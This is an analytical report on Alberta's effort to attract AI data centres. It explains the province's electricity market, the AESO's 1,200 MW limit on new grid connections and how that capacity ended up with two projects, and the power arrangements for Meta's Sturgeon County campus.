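# Alberta's bid to become an AI infrastructure hub after Meta's July 2026 data centre deal

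## Alberta's plan for AI data centres and how its electricity market works

On 8 July 2026 Meta announced that it would build a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton, Alberta. The project will cost more than C$13 billion, run on natural gas power and be Meta's first data centre in Canada, according to The Canadian Press' *Meta to build $13B data centre north of Edmonton, its first in Canada* (2026). Alberta's government had courted companies like Meta for about two years, and Nate Glubish, its minister of technology and innovation, said in the Government of Alberta's *Meta makes historic investment in Alberta* (2026) that the deal "happened by design". How much the government's plan accounts for the deal depends mostly on electricity.

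### Why power decides where an AI data centre goes

A data centre is a building full of servers that run digital services such as email, video and online banking. An AI data centre holds thousands of specialised chips that work together as one large computer to train AI models or answer users' questions. These chips use far more electricity than ordinary servers. Hyperscalers are companies, such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, that run very large data centres for their own services or for cloud customers. A conventional data centre needs 5 to 10 megawatts (MW), while a hyperscaler's AI data centre typically needs more than 100 MW, according to International Energy Agency figures in BetaKit's *Alberta's tech sector is embracing an AI data centre boom*.

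The projects proposed in Alberta are even larger. In March 2025 the average request for a grid connection was 540 MW, according to the Alberta Electric System Operator, or AESO (2025), which runs the province's grid and power market. By comparison, Edmonton drew 1,400 MW, and Lethbridge, a smaller city in the south, drew 150 MW.

Data centres also need land and fibre-optic cable, but these are mainly pass-or-fail requirements. A feasibility report for the Yukon, in Canada's far north, called the territory's lack of fibre links an "absolute red flag". Most of the populated south has fibre and open land, but few places have several hundred megawatts to spare. *We found every data centre in Canada* (Hemmadi, Reevely and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the business news outlet The Logic, concluded that energy is both the country's advantage and its constraint. It also cites a federal estimate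 from October 2025 that an AI data centre costs C$19.5 million to C$33.5 million per megawatt, most of it for computing equipment. A company loses a great deal of money if that equipment sits idle, so it cares about when the power will arrive as well as its price.

A developer could in principle build its own power plant instead of connecting to the grid. The law firm Bennett Jones argued in *Large Load Integration On Alberta's Electricity Grid* (2025) that most large data centres will still want a grid connection, because they need very reliable supply and new plants may not be ready in time.

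### How the market sets a price

Until 2001, regional monopolies in Alberta owned both the power plants and the wires. The province then opened generation to competition, and private companies have since built plants at their own expense and risk. Only Ontario has restructured its market in a comparable way, according to *Simplified versus integrated market designs*, a review of Alberta's system.

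An hourly auction sets the wholesale price of electricity. Generators offer quantities of power at prices they choose. The AESO ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive in a list called the merit order, as it explains in *How the pool price is determined*. Its controllers accept offers in that order until supply meets demand. The last offer they accept sets the price for the hour, known as the pool price. Every generator that is running receives that price, even if it offered power for less, according to the Utilities Consumer Advocate's *How Alberta's electricity generation market works*.

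A hypothetical example shows how a large new user can raise the price for everyone else. Suppose in one hour wind farms and industrial plants offer 6,000 MW at C$0, efficient gas plants offer 3,500 MW at C$30 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and older plants offer 2,000 MW at C$80. If demand is 9,000 MW, the price is C$30. A new 1,000 MW data centre would raise demand to 10,000 MW, so the controllers would have to call on the older plants, and the price would rise to C$80 for all buyers. If the data centre's owner also added a 1,000 MW plant offering power at C$30, the price would stay at C$30 as long as that plant was running in that hour.

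Alberta's market is "energy-only", meaning that generators are paid for the power they sell, not for standing ready to produce it. When demand is high, some of them ask very high prices to recover the cost of building their plants, a practice called economic withholding. Prices therefore swing widely. The average pool price fell from C$133.63 per MWh in 2023 to C$62.78 in 2024, the broadcaster Golden West reported from AESO data. Companies added more than 3,000 MW of generation in 2024, but natural gas prices also fell by about half, so the new plants do not explain the whole drop.

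High demand makes power expensive when supply is tight, but supply was not tight in December 2025. Demand set a record that month, yet the average price was only C$39.00. The *Wholesale Market Report Q4 2025* from the Alberta MSA, the province's market watchdog, attributes the low price to strong wind and extra output from a plant owned by the oil company Suncor.

Instead of relying on the hourly price, a data centre can sign a long-term contract with an independent power producer of its choice. The law firm Fasken (2025) counts this option among Alberta's main attractions.

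At present, Alberta's generators earn the same price wherever they are located. Under a reform called the Restructured Energy Market, they will receive prices that vary with local grid conditions. Most consumers will still pay one provincial price, but eligible large customers will have one chance to choose their local price instead, according to *Alberta's grid in transition*, an overview of the reform. That option could favour a data centre in an area with plenty of generation. The AESO plans a first roll-out in 2027 and a full transition in early 2028, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

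### Paying for the wires, and who decides what

Users pay for transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power across the province, separately from the power itself. Owners of the lines recover their costs through regulated charges, not an auction. Wires accounted for C$2,027.9 million of the C$2,465.0 million in operating costs that the AESO recorded for 2025 in its *Quarterly Stakeholder Report*. A large user signs a contract for demand transmission service (DTS), which lets it draw a set number of megawatts from the grid. A data centre that connects to the grid must pay for transmission even if it has a cheap source of power.

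The AESO is a not-for-profit organisation that operates the grid, plans new lines, connects customers and runs the wholesale market, according to the association of Alberta's rural municipalities (RMA, 2026). It decides whether and when a data centre can connect. The Alberta Utilities Commission (AUC) is a regulator. A developer that wants to build its own power plant needs the AUC's approval, according to the Government of Alberta.

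The AUC does not grant that approval automatically. In March 2026 it closed an application for a data centre's power plant because the application did not meet the filing requirements, and the developer had to submit it again. Bennett Jones considers that a June 2025 AUC decision involving the food company McCain also created significant obstacles for companies that want to supply their own electricity. The province intends to expand the AUC's role by making it the principal regulator of data centres of 10 MW or more, under a law that the legislature passed on 1 December 2026, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta passes data centre bill as debate over electricity costs continues* (2026).

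In British Columbia and Quebec, a developer deals mainly with a public utility, BC Hydro or Hydro-Québec, which plans the supply and has a limited amount to allocate. British Columbia makes data centre projects compete for a fixed 400 MW over two years. In Alberta, no public utility has to find power for Meta. Investors build new plants when they expect to profit from them, which can happen quickly when a wealthy customer is ready to buy the power.

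The Government of Alberta's *Alberta's AI data centres* calls the province's electricity market the only one in Canada where private companies can build new supply at their own cost. "Only" seems too strong, since Ontario has a restructured market too. Not everyone in the business sees self-supply as a benefit. In Taproot Edmonton's *As province pushes data centres, Edmonton operator says challenges await* (2025), an Edmonton data centre operator named Corse compared it to asking trucking companies to build highways, and complained that Alberta's power was "very expensive compared to the rest of the country".

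### The strategy of December 2024

The Government of Alberta published its *Artificial intelligence data centres strategy* on 4 December 2024 to make the province the most attractive place in North America to build AI data centres. The strategy has three "pillars": power capacity, sustainable cooling and economic growth. Most of its commitments are general. The more concrete ones include a review of regulatory timelines and a "concierge" team to guide investors through the approvals.

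The C$100 billion figure most often attached to the strategy comes from Glubish. Neither the government's overview of the strategy nor its fact sheet, *AI Data Centre Strategy* (2024), contains a dollar target. Glubish told reporters he hoped to see C$100 billion worth of AI data centres under construction within five years, according to Global News' *Alberta minister wants to see $100B in data centre infrastructure*. In a later interview for Daily Hive's *Why Alberta is attracting possible massive AI data centres*, the goal was "up to" C$100 billion. By 2026, the figure being cited was C$100 billion to C$200 billion in "potential" investment, as in Lexpert's *Alberta government rolls out online information hub on AI data centre development*.

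An outsider can check whether construction is under way by the end of 2029, but can't check potential investment. Under the original wording, Meta's C$13 billion would be about an eighth of the goal. That sum excludes chips, so the share would be larger if they were counted.

Early on, Glubish also promoted projects that would stay entirely off the grid, which he said meant "no risk to the grid in terms of reliability and affordability". Meta's project, however, combines new generation with a large grid connection.

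Natural gas is the strongest of the advantages that Alberta claims. The province produces about 60 per cent of Canada's supply, and gas plants can run at any hour and in any weather. But they also emit carbon dioxide. The Royal Bank of Canada's Climate Action Institute estimated in December 2024 that six gigawatts of gas power for data centres would produce 16 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, before any carbon capture.

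The cool climate lowers the cost of cooling, which can use up to 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity. But many northern places are cold, so Hemmadi and colleagues are right to rank climate well below energy. The government also points to low corporate taxes, although it has since added a levy on large data centres' computing equipment. The law meant to speed up approvals, the Expedited 120-Day Approvals Act, 2026, came more than a year after the strategy. It requires regulators to decide each permit within 120 days for designated projects worth at least C$250 million.

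The plan reflects Alberta's old ambition to sell something worth more than raw fuel. The province calls data centres "digital refineries" and cites a calculation by the energy economist Peter Tertzakian that C$2 of gas becomes roughly C$2,100 of AI output. The comparison overstates the gas's contribution, because much of that value comes from costly chips and from software made elsewhere. The government concedes that Meta will keep "the value of the intelligence".

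### The grid and the data centres Alberta started with

Alberta had 23,393 MW of installed generating capacity on 30 July 2026, according to the Government of Alberta's *By the numbers*. The province's highest hourly demand on record was 12,785 MW, on the evening of 11 December 2025. Not all of the difference is spare power, though it exceeds 10,000 MW, which would be enough for ten projects of Meta's size.

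Alberta can't always count on its full installed capacity, which is what all its plants could produce at their maximum. On a still winter evening, wind and solar farms produce little, and some gas plants may be out of service. During a cold snap in January 2024, the AESO had to ask Albertans to save power to avoid rolling blackouts. Demand had just reached a record 12,384 MW, and supply was short even though the province had ended 2023 with 20,777 MW installed.

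Demand is also rising, with little of the growth coming from AI. Average load was 10,316 MW in 2025, up 2.0 per cent from 2024, according to AESO's *Annual Market Stats 2025*. The December record was set in weather more than 10 degrees warmer than when the previous record was set. Over the past five years, load has grown by an average of 1.5 per cent a year, or about 150 MW. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power would add as much load as more than six years of growth at that rate.

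It is hard to establish how many data centres Alberta already has because the government gives two figures. The lower figure, 22, comes from a list that the consultancy GLJ drew up in March 2025. The list mainly covers commercial sites that the public can identify, such as telecom facilities and "colocation" buildings, which rent space for other companies' servers. The government warns that it is not a full census of companies' private facilities, cryptocurrency mines or hyperscale sites.

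The Government of Alberta's *AI data centres in Alberta*, from late 2026, gives the higher figure, "more than 60", without a source or definition. Nothing suggests that Alberta opened about 40 data centres in the meantime, so the most likely explanation is a broader count. The lower figure looks too low, since one commercial directory, Data Center Map's *Edmonton Data Centers*, lists 20 in Edmonton alone. Invest Alberta (2024), the province's investment agency, advertised 322 "data processing and hosting establishments", but that category appears to count businesses rather than buildings.

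The choice between 22 and 60 matters little for judging the Meta deal. Most existing data centres in Canada draw less than 100 megawatts, so Alberta had no experience of running one on the scale Meta proposes.

### Timeline, December 2024 to December 2026

- **4 December 2024:** Alberta publishes its AI Data Centres Strategy.
- **4 June 2025:** The AESO announces a limit of 1,200 MW on new grid connections for large data centres through 2028.
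- **Late 2025:** The AESO finishes allocating the 1,200 MW. A new provincial law, the Utilities Statutes Amendment Act, 2025, gives the utilities minister and the AESO broad powers to make rules for data centres.
- **11 December 2025:** Demand for electricity reaches its record of 12,785 MW.
- **12 March 2026:** The utilities minister approves the rules for the new power market, as recorded in AESO's *Restructured Energy Market (REM) ISO Rules*.
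- **2 July 2026:** The owners of the Greenlight gas plant, which is to supply Meta, commit the money to build it.
- **8 July 2026:** Meta announces its data centre in Sturgeon County.
- **18 November 2026:** The government introduces Bill 42, with new limits on where data centres can go, and outlines it in *New restrictions on data centres* (2026).
- **1 December 2026:** Bill 42 passes third reading. Its data centre provisions still await proclamation, the step that brings them into force.
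- **31 December 2026:** The levy on computing equipment is due to take effect, according to the law firm BLG's *Data Centre Regulation In Alberta* (2026).

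## The 1,200-megawatt limit on new grid connections

For years the AESO could assume that Alberta would have enough power for anyone who asked to connect. Over one five-year period it received 22 requests from electricity users, totalling 1,200 MW, while requests to connect new power plants exceeded those from users by 4,000 to 6,000 MW. Then, in 16 months, 44 projects asked for 17,000 MW, according to the AESO's *Large Load Integration Phase I*, an industry presentation from 4 June 2025. Requests from users now exceeded those from power plants by about 6,000 MW, and data centres accounted for nearly all of the power users requested.

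The AESO had 22 data centre projects in its connection queue in March 2025. That number rose to 29 by June and 33 by September, according to *Alberta to free up a huge amount of power* (Potkins, 2026). The table compares the load data centre projects requested with the highest hourly demand Alberta had recorded by each date. The July 2026 figure comes from the Government of Alberta, which notes that "requests are not approvals".

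| Date | Data centre load requested | Record demand at that date | Requests as a share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11,834 MW | 12,384 MW | 96 per cent |
| June 2025 | 16,229 MW | 12,384 MW | 131 per cent |
| September 2025 | about 20,700 MW | 12,384 MW | 167 per cent |
| 30 July 2026 | about 19,565 MW | 12,785 MW | 153 per cent |

In November 2025, data centre developers wanted to add nearly 20,000 MW of load by 2031 but had proposed less than 5,000 MW of new generation, according to Connect CRE's *Alberta Needs More Electricity for Data Centres*. In March 2025, 14 of the 22 projects were in the Calgary and Edmonton regions, where too many large users could overload the local network.

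### Why the queue overstates demand

Developers will probably never build most of these data centres. According to the AESO's *Connection Project Reporting*, the queue includes every project whose request for grid access the AESO has accepted. Many are at an early stage. Under the ordinary process, a developer posts security worth two months of charges shortly before it signs a contract. Until then, it risks fairly little money by waiting in the queue.

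Developers also have a reason to request more power than they will use. A hyperscaler looking for one campus can talk to several developers, each developer can offer it several sites, and each site needs its own request. Interconnection.fyi's *Alberta Data Center Records*, a list from late 2025, has six entries for the developer Beacon, each for at least 250 MW. Beacon may hope to build all six, but together they would need at least 1,500 MW, more than Edmonton uses. The Greenlight site and TransAlta's Keephills site also appear more than once, but that is because their developers plan to connect in phases.

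In the summer of 2025, only 15 projects, totalling 4,800 MW, qualified for a share of the grid. This total is better read as a low estimate of serious demand, because the AESO considered only load that developers wanted in 2027 or 2028. A sound project planned for 2030 would not have counted, although Potkins reports the 15 as the AESO's count of viable projects. Even this low estimate was four times what the AESO thought it could connect.

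### How the AESO arrived at 1,200 MW

Alberta's installed capacity exceeds its record demand by 10,608 MW, but the AESO needed to know how much extra load the grid could serve on a very cold evening in the winter of 2027/28. It used subtraction to calculate how much could be added without emergency steps such as asking the public to save power or cutting customers off.

| Step | MW | What the AESO counted |
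|---|---|---|
| Firm supply | 16,700 | Gas, hydro, biomass and storage; new plants that were far enough advanced; imports from British Columbia and Montana |
| Minus unavailable supply | 2,000 | The recent average for maintenance, breakdowns and reduced output |
| Minus operating reserves | 750 | Supply held back for emergencies |
| Minus winter peak | 12,750 | Forecast demand without the new data centres, plus a margin |
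| **Room for large loads** | **1,200** | |

Firm supply excludes all wind and solar power, because Alberta can't count on either at a winter peak. Even with imports included, firm supply is 6,693 MW below the 23,393 MW installed in July 2026. That gap is the largest reduction to the apparent surplus of 10,608 MW. Subtracting the outages and reserves as well leaves 1,165 MW, just under the AESO's 1,200 MW limit.

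The AESO (2025) called its scenario conservative, and some of its assumptions were. For example, it counted no imports over the McNeill link with Saskatchewan, which it considered unreliable. But it was optimistic in assuming that owners would bring mothballed plants back into service and in using average outages, since more plants than average could fail during a cold snap.

The demand forecast already looks too low. The record set in December 2025 was 35 MW above the peak that the AESO had forecast for winter 2027/28, including its margin. If the peak now grows by about 150 MW a year, in line with recent growth in average load, the same subtraction for that winter would leave less than 900 MW. New gas plants or stronger links to other provinces would raise that figure.

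Power companies nonetheless describe Alberta as having too much generation. In TransAlta's *Q3 2025 Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive John Kousinioris spoke of a "current oversupply of generation", and wholesale prices had averaged only C$51 per MWh that quarter. A surplus can exist alongside the connection limit because Alberta has plenty of power in most hours of the year, but the AESO was offering firm service, which it has to be able to supply even when the grid is tightest. A data centre willing to shut down for those few hours would put much less strain on the grid. The AESO had no suitable rate for such a customer in June 2025 and left the idea of "interruptible" service to Phase 2.

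Alberta's grid had room for new connections in large part because the province phased out coal power. According to Nieboer, an energy analyst, Alberta retired about 6,000 MW of coal generation between 2019 and 2023 and added even more gas and renewable capacity. Demand had been flat for over a decade, and the transmission lines that once served the coal plants were still there. Nieboer says the room won't grow quickly because a large gas plant takes five to seven years to build, while a data centre takes 18 to 36 months.

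Very large users can also destabilize the grid, a risk the subtraction doesn't account for. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. If a fault makes the voltage dip, a data centre may switch to its backup power, removing several hundred megawatts of demand at once. The grid then has too much generation, its frequency rises, and other equipment may disconnect to avoid damage. In March 2025 the AESO listed this risk among its concerns, along with sudden swings in a data centre's consumption. Extra power plants would not solve either problem, so the AESO has since set technical standards that data centres must meet to connect.

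The 1,200 MW limit equals about 9 per cent of Alberta's record demand. The AESO's *Large Load Integration Fact Sheet* (2025) described it as "a major shift for Alberta and the data centre industry" because it would add that much to peak electricity use. More importantly for developers, the queue in July 2026 was 16 times as large as the limit.

### The tests, the deposits and the sharing rule

The AESO restricted Phase 1 to projects that wanted at least 75 MW at one site in 2027 or 2028 and had already reached the stage of connection studies. Developers then had until 30 June 2025, less than four weeks after the announcement, to supply three things:

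- a letter of support from the municipality or county, confirming that zoning and permits were in place or on track;
- study results showing that the project could connect without upgrades to the transmission system;
- financial security of about C$14 million for every 100 MW the developer could expect to receive.

The security covered two months of transmission charges and the full penalty called "payment in lieu of notice", which a developer owes if it cancels, delays or reduces its contract without giving five years' notice. According to Bennett Jones, the AESO does not normally collect security for this penalty at that stage. It did so here because it wanted proof that developers had money and meant to build. A 970 MW share would require about C$136 million in security.

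The deposit may have deterred few developers. Bennett Jones reported in June 2025 that 15 projects met the AESO's initial criteria, and the AESO later counted 15 that had qualified. If these were the same projects, the timing and study requirements had already excluded most of the projects that did not qualify.

The AESO divided the 1,200 MW into first offers in proportion to the megawatts each developer had qualified. Since the qualified projects totalled 4,800 MW, each developer could expect a quarter of its qualified amount. A developer with 1,000 MW would get 250 MW, which it could use at a single site or spread over several. If a developer turned its offer down, the AESO would divide those megawatts among the rest in the same way.

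Because a quarter share is of little use to a company planning a gigawatt campus, the developers asked to trade their initial assignments with one another, and the AESO agreed. It also postponed the deadline for signing contracts from 4 August to October 2025, partly to give developers time to work out what the province's planned data centre levy would cost them.

### How two projects got everything

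Five developers had qualified, but by September 2025 only two still held a share of the 1,200 MW. The AESO's *Large Load Projects* lists the final allocations as 970 MW (81 per cent of the total) for "GLDC Load", the Greenlight site in Sturgeon County that became Meta's, and 230 MW for Keephills, TransAlta's site west of Edmonton.

Nieboer says only these two projects met the AESO's requirements, but the AESO counted 15 qualified projects. Capital Power's experience doesn't fit this explanation either. The generating company wanted to put a data centre of up to 1,500 MW beside its Genesee power station, but it told neighbours in its *Proposed Genesee Data Centre Project Update* (2025) that its allocation was too small for the project to go ahead. Other developers evidently faced the same problem, and they gave up or traded away their allocations.

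A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the 1,200 MW limit was transferred between projects. According to Nieboer, Greenlight had asked for about 1,800 MW and Keephills for about 395 MW. If all of that qualified, their first offers would have been about 450 MW and 100 MW, but they finished with all 1,200 MW between them. Some of the difference could have come from other sites belonging to the same two developers, but most of it probably came from their competitors.

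The pipeline company Pembina and its partner Kineticor were developing Greenlight. In October 2025 Pembina said the site had been allocated 907 MW, obtained through Phase 1 and "subsequent commercial efforts", according to TipRanks' *Pembina Pipeline provides update on proposed Greenlight Electricity Centre*. Pembina and Kineticor had passed the allocation on to an unnamed customer, which signed the transmission contract with the AESO. The rules allowed this because a contract could move to a new owner if it stayed at the same location, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Alberta Faces A Surge In AI Data Centre Power Demand* (2025) explains.

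Pembina (2025) still gave Greenlight's share as 907 MW on 6 November, although the AESO's final figure was 970 MW. The 63 MW difference is exactly what remained of the 1,200 MW limit after Greenlight's 907 MW and TransAlta's full award of 230 MW, so 907 is not a misprint of 970. The two figures probably describe different moments. Pembina was reporting what it had handed over, and one of its executives said in Pembina's *PBA Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the grid connection was now a matter between the customer and the AESO.

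The source of the 63 MW is less certain. In September the AESO had assigned the full 1,200 MW to three projects, but only two signed contracts. The AESO's November notice, *Data Centre Staged Energizations*, mentions an "aggregation" of megawatts after the original allocation. The most likely explanation is that the third project held the 63 MW and its share was merged into Greenlight's.

The same notice responded to some investors who had concluded that the Greenlight data centre was late because the AESO's November list showed a date of 2030 for part of it. The AESO said that such dates are deadlines, not targets, and that it would amend a contract if a customer was ready sooner. Pembina's customer was still aiming to start as early as 2027. But the contract allows some of the capacity set aside for 2027 and 2028 to go unused until 2030, while other developers wait.

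### What the excluded developers said

Capital Power had objected on the day the AESO announced the limit. In its article, which appears as the Business Council of Canada's *The AESO's approach to data centre development*, the company accused the AESO of "rationing opportunity" while other places were competing hard for the same investment. It argued that hyperscalers plan in gigawatts, and that a pro rata split would divide an already inadequate amount into shares that suited only smaller operators. It added that Genesee would increase its consumption over several years, giving the market time to build more supply.

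The prediction about small pieces was wrong, because trading gave one hyperscaler four-fifths of the limit. But Capital Power was right about the total, since 1,200 MW had room for only one project of Meta's size and Genesee could not be the second. Capital Power's argument about gradual growth is reasonable, but it depends on other companies finishing new plants on time, and the AESO would have had to promise firm service before anyone had committed to build them.

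Others thought the limit would do little harm. An analyst quoted in the Canadian Energy Centre's *Temporary Alberta grid limit unlikely to dampen data centre investment, analyst says* saw great potential in what remained, and the article put the investment possible under the limit at up to C$130 billion. That figure looks far too high, because 1,200 MW of data centres would cost about C$23 billion to C$40 billion at the federal estimate of C$19.5 million to C$33.5 million per megawatt. The article's argument that developers could get around the limit by supplying their own power is stronger. But Snyder (2025), in *TransAlta secures access to Alberta’s grid under AI data-centre plan*, noted that they would have to do without the grid as a backup until Alberta had more generation.

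The AESO argued that it had to set a limit. Its chief executive, Aaron Engen, said connecting every large load "would impair grid reliability", and the AESO cannot sign firm-service contracts it does not expect to honour. It had previously assessed each project separately, but that no longer worked when dozens of projects were competing for the same spare supply. It chose a proportional split because the law requires it to give everyone a reasonable opportunity to connect.

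This is a good argument for a limit, but who should profit from it is a separate question. The AESO made grid access valuable by capping it, and gave it away to developers who could then trade it. Pembina and Kineticor agreed to sell their customer a piece of land with a power connection for about C$190 million. The price covers both, with no separate figure for the connection, but an auction would have let Alberta's other electricity users share in the connection's value.

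Developers continued to question how the AESO had calculated the limit. According to the AESO's *Phase 2A* (2026), members of an industry working group that included Capital Power, Beacon and TransAlta asked to question the AESO's chief engineer about the assumptions, and the session took place on 10 December 2025. Alberta set its new demand record on the evening of 11 December.

Projects without a share could finish their connection studies, but the AESO then put them on hold. They could stay in the queue, which helps explain why it still held close to 20,000 MW in July 2026. Capital Power dropped the open houses it had planned for Genesee in 2025 and turned to Phase 2, in which the AESO would favour data centres that bring their own generation.

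## Meta's data centre in Sturgeon County

Meta was the unnamed Greenlight customer that took over the 970 MW grid contract. On 8 July 2026 it broke ground in Alberta's Industrial Heartland, a zone of refineries and petrochemical plants north of Edmonton. Meta says the data centre will be its 33rd worldwide, and Quartz (2026) reported that it will be the company's largest outside the United States.

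### The campus

The site covers 1,750 acres, or about 7 square kilometres. The buildings will have about 2.9 million square feet of floor space, according to the Government of Alberta. Even if all of it were on one storey, it would cover less than 4 per cent of the site. Roads, substations and cooling equipment will need more land, but Meta has plenty of room to expand.

The general contractor is Frost Collective, a joint venture of Clark Builders and PCL Construction. The engineering firm Stantec and the oilfield services company SLB are also on the team, according to ConstructConnect's *Meta to Build $13B Data Center North of Edmonton*. Meta expects about 3,000 workers on site at peak construction and more than 300 permanent jobs afterwards, or about C$43 million of investment per permanent job.

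Meta will also spend about C$60 million on local infrastructure, including roads and water systems, and offer yearly grants to local non-profits. The C$60 million is less than 0.5 per cent of the project's cost. The Government of Alberta says the investment also includes new digital links between Alberta and the rest of North America.

Meta plans to cool the equipment with liquid in a closed loop. The liquid absorbs heat from the chips, outdoor coolers release that heat into the air, and the same liquid returns to the chips. Conventional cooling towers evaporate water to remove heat, using about 2.6 million gallons a year per megawatt, according to a figure the province cites from the chipmaker Nvidia. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would need 2.6 billion gallons a year, or nearly 10 billion litres if these are US gallons.

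Meta expects its closed-loop data centre to need water only for domestic uses, fire protection and equipment maintenance. Gary Demasi, its vice-president of data centre strategy and development, said the site would use "less than a typical Alberta golf course". He did not give a volume, and his comparison covers only the data centre. Castaldo (2026) noted in *Meta to spend $13-billion to build AI data centre in Alberta* that power plants also consume water.

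### What the C$13 billion leaves out

Meta's figure of more than C$13 billion covers the data centre but not the AI chips inside it or the C$4.6 billion gas plant, which Pembina, Kineticor and an infrastructure fund run by Morgan Stanley are building.

The chips will probably cost far more than the buildings. In June 2026 Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy research firm Enverus, put the typical cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at US$60 billion (Varcoe, 2026, *Data Centre Progress in Alberta Set to Speed Up*). That is about C$85 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate, more than six times Meta's figure.

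Peters & Co., a Calgary investment firm, reached a similar total, estimating that Greenlight and another proposed project, with a combined demand of 2.6 gigawatts, could require nearly C$200 billion. Imported chips would make up more than half of that, and direct investment in Alberta could exceed C$50 billion, or about C$19 billion per gigawatt. Meta's data centre and the gas plant together come to C$17.6 billion, close to the per-gigawatt estimate.

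These estimates are much higher than the federal one from October 2025, which implies at most C$33.5 billion for a gigawatt. The federal figure looks too low for this project, since Meta is spending C$13 billion, not including chips.

Meta's own figure for the deal equals an eighth of Alberta's C$100 billion goal, but the deal contributes much more if the cost of the chips counts. Kearl calculated that a 900 MW project would supply about three-quarters of the goal, although most of that money would go to suppliers abroad.

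The project is fairly small for Meta, which expected capital expenditures of US$125 billion to US$145 billion in 2026 alone. The roughly US$9 billion for Alberta will be spread over several years. Meta has also announced a 5,000 MW data centre in Louisiana.

### From the first reports to the groundbreaking

Pembina and Kineticor announced the Greenlight power project in February 2025 without naming a customer. Kineticor said then that the plant could supply a data centre on the same site or sell its power into the grid.

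On 3 October 2025, Snyder (2025) reported in *Meta, Pembina near deal to build massive Alberta AI data centre* that the customer would be Meta, citing three unnamed sources. One of them said the developer Beacon was also involved. Beacon had several sites in the connection queue, so it may have been one of the developers that gave up grid capacity to Greenlight, but that is speculation.

Later that month Pembina announced the customer's grid contract and the land sale. The sale had closed by December, according to a Pembina update. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that in December Capital Power signed a binding memorandum to negotiate a contract to supply an unnamed data centre developer with 250 MW from 2028. Capital Power's later contract with Meta has the same size and starting year, so the developer was almost certainly Meta.

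By June 2026, several signs of the project were public. Contractors had begun grading the site under a county permit issued in May. The provincial cabinet passed an order allowing a little-known company to acquire land in Sturgeon County for a gas plant and an adjacent data centre, and the AUC approved a plant of up to 1,864 MW. The province's lobbyist registry showed that Facebook Canada had hired consultants to discuss data centre policy with the government. Greenlight's owners made their final investment decision, committing the money to build, on 2 July, and Meta confirmed its role six days later.

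Meta had therefore secured its grid contract about nine months before the announcement and its land about seven months before. At that point Alberta had a strategy and a team courting investors, but many of its rules for data centres were unfinished. According to two of Snyder's sources, the province's plan for a 2 per cent levy had caused an uproar among developers, including Meta, and the government had promised to revise it. Meta had no final agreement with the gas plant and could still have withdrawn, so the later rules may have helped to keep it in Alberta, although they can't explain why it came.

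### Why Meta chose the site

Meta has given only brief reasons for its choice. In the province's announcement, Demasi cited the county's "strong access to infrastructure and energy", its workforce and its community partners, advantages that most places competing for data centres would also claim. He was more specific at the news conference in Calgary, crediting Glubish with "putting Alberta on our radar". This supports the government's claim that its promotion mattered, although a company has good reason to praise a minister when announcing a project alongside him.

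*Meta makes one of the largest private-sector investments in Canadian history*, published by the province's investment agency, Invest Alberta, attributes the investment to available energy, regulatory certainty, a site ready for building and sufficient infrastructure. Regulatory certainty is the least convincing reason, because the levy was in dispute when Meta was securing its grid contract.

Sturgeon County's mayor, Alanna Hnatiw, put more emphasis on the location. "We didn't even look for data centres," she told Varcoe. She said companies searching for sites had found the county, and that the land had been zoned for heavy industry for decades. The county added data centres to its zoning bylaw in 2022, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Sturgeon County residents call for transparency on data centres* (2026), about two years before the province published its strategy.

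The grid contract was probably decisive. Many places have industrial land and natural gas, but few could also offer nearly a gigawatt of grid power within about two years, with a large gas plant to follow. Greenlight was the only site in Alberta that could. The government helped bring Meta to the province, but the AESO's allocation and the trading that followed made this project possible.

### The power figures and how they fit together

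Five power figures appear in announcements and news reports about the project, and they are easy to confuse because three are close to one gigawatt.

| Figure | What it measures | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 932 MW | Nameplate capacity of the gas plant, meaning its rated maximum output | Starts in the second half of 2030 |
| 970 MW | The most Meta may draw from the grid under its transmission contract | Available as early as 2027 |
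| 1,000 MW | Meta's description of the data centre's size | Construction runs through 2029 |
| 250 MW | Power that Capital Power will sell to Meta from existing plants | Starts in the second half of 2028, for more than 10 years |
| 1,800 MW | Possible demand from the full campus | No public date |

Meta has to buy its electricity separately from the 970 MW grid contract, and Capital Power will supply 250 MW of it. That 250 MW is part of the 970 MW, so adding the two figures would count the same power twice.

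Invest Alberta describes a two-phase project with about 970 MW of grid-connected power in total. Meta's figure of "1GW" is probably that number rounded up. Meta has not explained the 30 MW difference, but it is too small to affect an assessment of the project.

The provincial news release of 8 July described Greenlight as a "970MW" gas plant, apparently confusing the plant's capacity with the grid contract. The government's table lists the plant at 932 MW, with a note that this is distinct from the 970 MW grid allocation. Clark Builders' project page, *Sturgeon Data Centre*, gives "approximately 1.6 GW of compute capacity", which matches none of the other figures. It could describe a stage of expansion, but Clark Builders does not explain it.

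The province defines the 1,800 MW as grid power plus on-site generation "over time". The gas plant and the grid contract add up to 1,902 MW, so in principle Meta could reach 1,800 MW without any further supply. But if the whole plant stopped, the grid contract would cover only 970 MW, and Meta would have to shut down the other 830 MW of load or find backup power for it.

A larger gas plant would reduce that risk. Greenlight's owners already have approval to double the plant's capacity to 1,864 MW. If Meta wanted more power from the grid instead, it would have to apply through Phase 2, according to the AESO.

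The Logic reported that Meta declined to give a timeline for expanding. In January 2026, TD Securities analyst Michael Elias wrote that the site could eventually grow to six gigawatts. That would be nearly half of Alberta's record demand and more than three times the generation approved at Greenlight, so it seems a distant possibility.

### The years before the gas plant opens

Meta's contract could give it grid power as early as 2027, but the data centre will probably open later. In July 2026, the company expected it to be operational in two to three years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Capital Power expects the site to begin drawing power in the second half of 2028. The Government of Alberta's project record shows construction continuing through 2029. These dates are compatible if Meta opens some halls while it builds others.

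The gas plant is due to start in the second half of 2030, according to CP24's *Green light for Greenlight* (2026). If both projects stay on schedule, the data centre will run without it for one to two and a half years. The grid will have to supply the site during that time unless Meta adds temporary generators, which it has not announced.

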